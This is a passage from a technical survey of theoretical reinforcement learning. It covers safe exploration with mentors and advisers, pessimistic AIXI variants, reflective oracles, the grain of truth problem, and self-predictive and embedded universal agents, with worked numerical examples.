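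"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the definition supports, because an event also stops being accessible if the world becomes safer. Suppose that pulling a lever at step t destroys the agent with probability 1/t². This probability eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so destruction counts as inaccessible. Yet an agent that pulls the lever at every step from step 2 onwards survives forever with probability 1/2, and if it survives, it has lost no abilities. The theorem is therefore bleak only for dangers that remain about as dangerous over time.

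### No policy is safe in every world

Even a cleverer agent cannot always explore everything except the traps, as a short example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the actions are swapped. An agent that starts with a with probability p loses everything with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least half, so in that world the agent loses at least half of the available reward on average, however well it reasons. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

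Caution has a drawback for the same reason. If the lever is good, an agent that never pulls it gives up 0.1 per step forever and never learns that it did. One of the three researchers who proved the 2020 theorem recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a sufficient height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

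The maximiser isn't inherently cautious either. It would pull the lever if the optimistic program had a weight above 0.9, and whether it should depends entirely on whether the weights are reliable. Guaranteeing that an agent avoids traps requires an additional source of knowledge. Most of the theory assumes that there are no traps or that the environment restarts. The proposals below mostly rely on somebody who already knows how to avoid traps.

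### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen announced the 2020 result in the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* with the advice "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or another trusted party should explore for the agent.

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, follows this advice. It keeps one posterior over environments and another over policies that the mentor might be following, and it updates the second only on actions that the mentor chose. Most of the time it acts like AIXI, but sometimes it lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information from watching the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. Inq schedules its exploration in much the same way, but takes the exploratory steps itself.

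The guarantees for Mentee assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have some prior weight, that the prior has finite entropy, and that the effective horizon is bounded. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run the value of its policy is at least that of the mentor's. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from watching the mentor, it can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

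Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still enter a trap while it is maximising, if its posterior is wrong about where an action leads. Even if the mentor never touches the lever, Mentee can still pull it when the optimistic program has a weight of 0.95. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's own history, so it holds trivially once Mentee is in a trap, where the mentor could do no better.

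In the experiment, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the sampler, Inq, BayesExp and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into a trap, but they had no access to the mentor's knowledge. The result therefore reflects the value of that knowledge more than the merit of Mentee's schedule. The experiment did not include a plain maximiser.

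### Acting on the worst plausible program

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also changes the maximising part. Its agent acts as follows at each step.

1. Rank the programs by posterior weight and keep the top ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number just below 1.
2. Find the policy whose value under the worst of these programs is highest. Call that value Y.
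3. Draw one program and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and work out the value X of following that mentor in that world.
4. Ask the mentor to act if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

Posterior sampling is used here only to decide when to ask. Suppose the optimistic program about the lever has a weight of 0.93. A maximiser pulls the lever, since the expected value of pulling is 0.93 and the safe action is worth 0.9. With β = 0.95, the agent must also consider the other program, which values a pull at 0, so it takes the safe action.

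In the long run the agent's value is at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero, as with Mentee. The new result concerns events that have never happened. For any event that a program can check for quickly enough, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the true program's prior weight and c is a constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause it.

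The proof uses a twin again, but with the opposite prediction. This twin matches the true program until the event happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until the event happens, the twin's weight is exactly c times the true program's. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the programs the agent keeps, so every policy that causes the event now is worth 0 in the worst case. The agent therefore picks another policy or asks its mentor. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI avoid actions in the same way, but this agent has a mentor who can show that an avoided action is harmless.

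The method is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know which events are bad, or even how to describe them, but it requires extreme pessimism. If c is 2⁻²⁰ and w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, β must be within 10⁻³⁸ of 1 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long run of the mentor's actions to raise w, the true program's weight. If w is 0.5, a β within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 is enough. No single β covers all events, because more complicated ones have smaller values of c.

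The agent also avoids new events that would be good. It will leave a new cure to the mentor, as it would a new disaster. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. Nobody can run the agent with a large class of programs. The theorem also assumes that the true program is in the class and that true rewards never drop below some positive number.

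*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same idea to a probability of harm instead of a value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest that any plausible theory assigns. As with the imitator that asks for help, the threshold for "plausible" has to be well below the true theory's prior weight. A lower threshold leads to more false alarms from far-fetched theories.

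### Posterior sampling with an adviser

Kosoy's method still chooses actions by posterior sampling, but the agent can hand any step to an adviser and see what the adviser does. The adviser only has to be *sane*, which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. An adviser can qualify even if it wastes most of its steps.

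Each hypothesis describes both the world and how a sane adviser would behave in it. The agent draws a hypothesis and, for a fixed number of steps, follows a policy that is optimal for it. The agent drops hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser a positive probability of taking that action. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser.

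In the lever example, delegation solves the problem that the agent learns nothing by refraining. When the agent samples the optimistic program, it would pull the lever, but it delegates because no sane adviser would ever pull it if the other program were true. Suppose an adviser who knew that the lever was good would pull it 20 per cent of the time. Each time the adviser leaves the lever alone, the odds of the optimistic program fall by a fifth. After 11 such delegations, the program's weight has dropped from 0.1 to below 0.01, so with η = 0.01 the agent discards the program and never asks about the lever again. If the lever is good, the probability that the adviser pulls it at least once in those 11 delegations is 0.914.

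The guarantee is stronger than Mentee's because Kosoy measures regret from the beginning, so an agent in a trap counts as having failed. With a discount factor γ, the total available discounted reward is on the order of 1/(1 − γ). Regret grows only as the 3/4 power of this total, and the number of delegations as the 1/4 power. For γ = 0.9999, ignoring all other factors, the agent loses 1,000 out of 10,000 and delegates about ten times.

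Those other factors are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound becomes informative only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 28 million, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. Kosoy must also assume finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the agent to γ in advance.

Kosoy arrived at this trade-off in stages. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covered general environments, but its adviser had to know both the environment and the reward and be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* required less of the adviser but covered only finite Markov decision processes. A commenter under Kosoy's post doubted that the result covers traps, because the proof discards states that the agent can't reach from the start. The objection seems mistaken, because an agent can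 reach a trap from the start but can't leave it. Cohen and Hutter later described the 2019 bound as one for environments with states of no return.

### Larger worlds, and no adviser

In a finite world, an agent can eventually ask about every state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) dealt with agents that may never see the same state twice, but addressed only their safety. Plaut and colleagues extended that work to reward. They assume that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Their agent first works out what an ordinary learner would do. It takes that action if the mentor has already shown it in a state within a small distance of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor for help.

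Staying safe over a long run requires a small total risk. A risk of 1/√T per step tends to zero as the number of steps T grows, but over T steps it adds up to √T expected disasters. Plaut and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the total risk that tends to zero as T grows. They also show that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. They compare separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so the agent gets no credit for doing its best inside a trap. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs has no guarantee of improving on a mediocre mentor.

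If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bound on the share of steps in which the agent asks is T^(−1/(2n+2)), leaving out constants.

| Numbers per state | Share of questions over a million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which amounts to always detecting when a situation is unfamiliar.

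*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option to abstain. At each step the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. Acting earns a positive reward in familiar situations, and the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent experiments only within a trusted distance of what it knows and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. If situations come from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step tends to zero. An agent that always acts on the first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss.

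They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. In one possible world, acting always gives a reward of 1. In the other, that reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance, so acting gives −999. If the two worlds are equally likely, an agent that acts even once loses at least 499.5 on average compared with the best policy, and an agent that always abstains loses 500.

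## Can the agent be computed, and can it be one of the programs it considers?

All the agents so far act on a posterior over programs, but this posterior can't be computed for the class of all computable environments. Almost every proof about these agents also assumes that one of the programs correctly describes the environment, which may be false if the environment contains a second agent of the same kind.

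### What a computer can find out about the posterior

A program's weight depends on the probability it assigns to the history, and some programs run forever without producing that number. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish these programs from slow ones that eventually finish. So a computer can only calculate the weights in stages. At stage k, it runs the first k programs for k steps each and uses whatever results it has.

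Suppose a 3-bit program gives the history a probability of 1/4, and a 5-bit program has produced nothing after a million steps. If these are the only programs, the first one's estimated weight is 1. One step later, the second program gives the history a probability of 1. Multiplying each program's prior by the probability it gives the history yields 1/8 · 1/4 = 1/32 for the first and 1/32 · 1 = 1/32 for the second, so the first program's estimated weight drops to 0.5. With infinitely many programs, a late result like this is possible at every stage.

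*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls a quantity *limit-computable* if a computer can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is, and *estimable* if a computer can approximate it to any precision requested in advance. The universal posterior is limit-computable, so estimates of its weights converge to the true weights, but in general it isn't estimable.

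AIXI's choice of action is even harder to compute. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values may keep switching order, in which case the computer never settles on either action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI isn't limit-computable, although a version that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best is.

### The grain of truth problem

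In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other while repeatedly playing the same game. They required each player's beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, a positive probability for what the other players really do. Even a broad class of computable hypotheses fails to meet this condition when the other players are learners too.

The game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 follows a computable, deterministic rule meant to learn to predict every computable opponent. Player 2 can run the same rule to find out which side player 1 will show, and then show the other. Player 2's policy is computable, but player 1 loses every round. So any deterministic rule that learns to predict every computable opponent must be uncomputable,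 and a world containing a player who uses it falls outside the class of computable worlds.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains its own mixture but not its own policy, so it does not include an environment with a second AIXI in it. The convergence theorems therefore don't cover what either agent will learn in that environment.

Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* works through the case of two players. If player 2 adds player 1's policy to its hypotheses, its mixture changes, and its own best policy may change too. Player 1 must then add that new policy, which may change player 1's best policy again. The theory needs a class that already contains the best policies for agents that use that class as their hypotheses.

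Small classes of this kind are easy to find. Kalai and Lehrer give one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in each round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For each time t, the class contains a policy that cooperates until t and defects from then on. It also contains a policy that never defects first. Every policy in the class defects forever once either player has defected. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these policies does best by cooperating until shortly before the opponent is likely to stop, and this is also a policy in the class. The class of all policies contains every best response too, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive weight.

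### How a reflective oracle works

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine T, given input x, outputs α with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

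This last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output α with probability above 1/2, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false, because the machine would never output α after a yes and would always output α after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine outputs α with probability 1 − r. When r = 1/2, that probability is exactly 1/2, so the rule allows a random answer. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer yes to this question with probability 1/2.

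The oracle also deals with machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs α with probability 0.5, outputs β with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle picks a number between 0.5 and 0.7 for α, gives β the rest, and answers all questions as if these were the machine's probabilities. Every machine then has output probabilities that sum to 1, so a designer can list all the machines without first finding out which ones stop.

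With such an oracle, an agent can calculate a best policy even if the world contains other agents who are doing the same.

1. **Find a machine's probabilities.** The agent asks whether the probability of α is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions bring it down to about a millionth. The agent never runs the machine, which is why two agents can predict each other without an endless loop of simulations.
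2. **Combine the game with the other players.** From one player's point of view, the rules of the game and the other players' policies together form a single environment. If the oracle can be used to estimate each part, it can be used to estimate the whole.
3. **Estimate the value of each action.** The agent looks far enough ahead that the remaining rewards hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.001.
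4. **Choose between the actions.** Estimates alone can't settle an exact tie, so the agent constructs a machine that outputs α with probability ½ · (value of α − value of β + 1) and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If α is worth 0.6 and β 0.4, the machine's probability is 0.6 and the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good.

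The resulting policy uses only the oracle and an ordinary program, so it belongs to the class of policies that such machines can carry out. Wyeth and colleagues also construct a policy in the class that gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed share of the probability that any other member gives it. A player can use this policy as a prior over unknown opponents. With a suitable oracle, the class contains all estimable policies and only limit-computable ones. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a limit-computable reflective oracle in 2016 for machines with two output symbols, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to larger alphabets.

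### Learning to play an equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best response to the other players' policies. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching policy. Wyeth and colleagues first consider players who know the game, repeat it forever and see each other's moves. If all of them maximise expected reward and take their priors from the oracle's class, their play eventually looks like an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε above zero. In matching pennies, for example, two such players who care almost only about the next round both end up showing each side about half the time.

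This seems to contradict older impossibility theorems, because a maximiser has no reason to randomise unless two actions are exactly equal in value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that adding a small random real number to each reward gives exact ties probability zero, and the players fail to learn. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it leaves out almost all such rewards, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values tie exactly. They are correct, but their reply shows that the maximisers' equilibrium in matching pennies depends on exact ties that only the oracle can maintain.

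If the players don't know the game, maximisers may never explore enough to learn it. Wyeth and colleagues therefore switch to posterior sampling. Each player starts with a prior over all environments that a machine with the oracle can produce, and needn't know that other players exist.

1. The game and the other samplers together form an environment in the player's class.
2. By the 2016 theorem, the expected gap between the sampler's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class.
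3. The probability that a given player is within ε of a best response therefore tends to 1, and with finitely many players this is true of all of them at once.

For the first part to hold, the sampler's own policy must be in the class. This requires a prior whose weights are estimable and sum to exactly 1. Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the kth machine meet both conditions. The usual weights based on program length may sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.9, one draw in ten returns no program and the agent gets stuck. Ordinary Bayesian mixtures still work with such a shortfall, but a sampler needs the actual weights.

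The sampler follows each program it draws for a whole effective horizon, but a policy must give the probability of the next action from the history alone, which doesn't record the draw. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by using the actions since the last draw as evidence of which program the agent is following. Suppose the weights are 0.571 for a program that recommends left and 0.429 for one that recommends right. After one step to the left, the agent can infer that it drew the first program, and it keeps going left. This inference is valid because the drawn program chose the actions, and it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about which program is true.

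The theorem is weaker than the word "equilibrium" may suggest. Two players who defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, and so are players in a trap where nothing they do matters. Like the 2016 theorem, this one sets no time limit. The policies are limit-computable, so a computer could approximate them, but nobody would know how good the approximation was. All players must also consult the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that assumption. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

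### Agents that forecast their own actions

An agent that can be in its own class can also make predictions about itself. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined such an agent and called it Self-AIXI. It keeps the usual mixture over environments, which it updates on observations. It also keeps a second mixture, over policies that it might itself be following, and updates that one on its own actions:

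ω(π | h, a) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h).

Here ω is the weight of policy π, and ζ is the weighted average of all the policies' action probabilities. For each possible action, Self-AIXI calculates the reward it would expect if it took that action now and then behaved as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI optimises only the next one and predicts the rest. Once ζ has learned that the agent keeps making such improvements, it predicts further ones too.

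A sampler with action tendencies uses a policy's weight as the probability of acting on it. In Self-AIXI the weight only affects a forecast, and the agent can act differently from it. Self-AIXI also avoids self-delusion, the error of taking one's own action as evidence about the world, because each action changes only the weights of policies.

In the two-lever example, the right lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with 0.25. Suppose Self-AIXI pulls lever 1 and gets nothing. The weight of the policy that prefers lever 1 rises to 0.9, so the agent expects to pull lever 1 again. But the weight of the world in which lever 1 is right falls to 0.25. Lever 1 now has an expected payout of 0.375 and lever 2 one of 0.625, so the agent pulls lever 2, contrary to its forecast. An agent that counted its pull as evidence about the world would have stayed with lever 1.

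Forecasting its own actions is useful to an agent if its control over them can fail. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it plans its actions and never predicts them. An agent with a model of its own behaviour can learn that entering such a room leads to erratic actions, and stay out.

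### A gap in the proof, and a repair

Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI's policy converges to that of AIXI's in expectation under the agent's mixture over environments. They also tested approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

Wyeth describes two gaps in the proof. First, it assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, and Catt and colleagues give no class for which this is true. Reflective oracles provide one. Second, the proof relies on a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", which they conjecture but do not prove. Roughly, the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy must not be too much larger after the worst next action than after the action it actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ratio of the two must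 stay below 1.11. Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

In Wyeth's counterexample, an agent on an island wants to reach another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying gives 0.5 per step, jumping gives 0 for one step, swimming then gives 1 forever and sinking gives 0 forever. AIXI jumps, because jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9. Suppose Self-AIXI forecasts that it would keep staying while on the island and, once in the water, would swim with probability 0.5. Jumping then appears to be worth 0.45, so it stays. It would certainly swim if it were in the water, but it never gets there, so its forecast never improves. Judged by that forecast, its shortfall is 0.4 on the island and would be 0.5 in the water, a ratio of 1.25, so the condition fails.

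Kim and Lee repair the result by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ. With two actions and τ = 0.01, the agent jumps by chance about once in 200 steps, discovers that it swims, and corrects the forecast. The proof generalizes this example.

1. Every action has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. Any particular series of five actions therefore has a probability of at least 0.005⁵, or about 3 in a trillion.
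2. If the agent were badly wrong about what follows such a series, its predictions along its own path would be wrong by at least that tiny fraction of the error. Those predictions become accurate in the long run, so the errors about departures from the path must also disappear.
3. The agent then knows which single change of action would help and makes it. If no single change gains more than 0.005 on average, even after a few departures, then with a discount factor of 0.9 and 39 steps of such changes, the total gain from switching to the best policy is at most about 0.066.

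The repaired agent comes within ε of the best possible value and stays there on almost every run, where ε depends on τ. This differs from the result Catt and colleagues wanted, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment instead of with AIXI. The random actions can also be dangerous. If a single careless action led to sinking, an agent that made this mistake on average once in 200 steps would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

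### A universal agent without a world model

The same proof method works for AIQI, Kim and Lee's agent that predicts its future reward directly. Its hypotheses are programs that take a history and an action and give probabilities for the total discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. They don't give probabilities for observations or actions. AIQI weights each program by how well it has predicted past totals.

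AIQI can check a prediction made at step t only after H steps, so the outcomes of its latest predictions are always unknown. Environment models don't have this difficulty. AIQI handles it by rotating through N predictors, with N at least as large as H. Each predictor makes a prediction every N steps, by which time the outcome of its previous one is known. The theorem requires N to be somewhat larger than H, because the proof uses the extra steps to cover departures from the agent's usual behaviour.

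Kim and Lee's theorem shows how to set these numbers so that the final gap is at most ε. The table lists the values for ε = 0.1.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random actions, at most | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Steps of reward in each prediction | 66 | 917 |
| Levels of total reward, at least | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Predictors in rotation, at least | 104 | 1,307 |

With these settings, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays at or below 0.1 on almost every run, though the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes. It covers geometric discounting and any discounting that fades faster. For γ = 0.9 and two actions, the proof requires the predictions along the agent's own path to be correct to within about 10⁻¹²⁹ before the bound applies.

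The main condition is again a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because AIQI's predictions affect its later actions, which in turn affect its future reward. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to construct a class that meets it. If several AIQI agents play a game and each has a grain of truth, on almost every run they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium and stay in it. This is a stronger guarantee than the one for samplers, whose departures from equilibrium become ever less probable but may still recur. However, AIQI's designer must fix ε in advance, whereas the samplers' theorem holds for every ε at once.

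AIQI does badly if it learns from somebody else's history. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, each episode has a fixed number of actions. Choosing action 1 every time gives a reward of 1 at the end, starting with action 1 and then deviating gives 0, and starting with any other action gives about 1/3. The previous player often started with action 1 but kept choosing it to the end only one time in six. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 gives an average reward of 1/6, so it starts with another action, even though it could get 1 by choosing action 1 every time. AIXI would learn the best policy from this history because it is *self-optimising* and models what the actions do rather than what the previous player earned from them.

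### One mixture over agent and world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them in hypotheses called universes. As in Ortega's imitation agent, these are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its observations. Ortega's agent samples a program and updates only on observations. The embedded agent updates its weights on the programs using both its actions and its observations, then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the resulting predictions. Its own action can therefore change its beliefs about the world, including the other agents in it.

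Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against what may be a copy of itself. Each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent assigns a weight of 0.8 to universes in which the other player is a copy, split equally between those where both cooperate and those where both defect. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the four possible pairs of moves.

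| | Probability that the other cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, counted as evidence | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Defect, counted as evidence | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Cooperate, treated as an intervention | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Defect, treated as an intervention | 0.5 | 0.65 |

An agent that counts its action as evidence (*evidential decision theory*) cooperates, and one that treats it as an intervention (*causal decision theory*) defects. Two copies of the first agent earn 0.7 each when they meet, while two copies of the second earn 0.3 each. Philosophers still disagree about which way of choosing is rational.

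Conditioning on the action is justified here if the universes correctly describe the reasoning that both players carry out. That reasoning is a common cause of the action and the result, and it is still at work when the agent chooses. The case looks similar to that of the sequence model that opened a box and wrongly concluded that the prize must be inside, which also involved a common cause. But there the expert had opened the right box because the expert had seen the prize, and that cause was absent when the model acted.

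The paper's second argument for conditioning is weaker. It is that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. This is accurate, but the box example shows how using conditional probabilities leads these models into error.

A grain of truth, meaning some prior weight on the true universe with this agent in it, gives some protection. If that weight is a thousandth, the mixture's total surprise exceeds the true universe's by at most 10 bits, counting actions and observations together. The two-lever agent that stayed with the wrong lever forever had no such hypothesis, because neither of its specialists was really choosing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, with a grain of truth, the embedded agent's predictions about itself and the world converge to the truth along the history it actually experiences. To construct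 a class of programs that contains the true universe, the paper uses reflective oracles and a new device called a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that programs in its own class can use.

An agent's predictions can converge along the path of play without its ever testing what would have happened had it acted otherwise. An agent that believes "if I defect, the other player will defect too" may cooperate forever and never find out if that is true. So the equilibria that the paper proves such agents reach are *subjective*, meaning that each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs, including those about how its choice is linked to the choices of others. The paper's proof that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true links requires further conditions.

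The initial strength of these links depends on the prior. A program for a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent needs to include the agent's code only once, so it is far shorter than a program for a universe with two particular unrelated agents of that length. But there are many possible unrelated agents, and their combined weight may rival that of the copy, so the choice of programming language affects how strongly the agent expects to meet a copy of itself. The paper proves that a universal prior always creates some association between the agent's policy and its environment.

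Wyeth argues that the choice between separate and joint mixtures matters less than it seems if both use the same reflective oracle. Each mixture then assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. With enough evidence, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its actions and its surroundings are linked, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that they aren't. But in a single game against a possible copy, neither agent has time to learn, and the two kinds of agent may act differently.

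One could also treat the embedded agent's predictions of observations as a single environment and give it to an ordinary maximiser, which would act exactly as the embedded agent does. But a sampler with only that environment in its class would draw it every time, and so would stop exploring.
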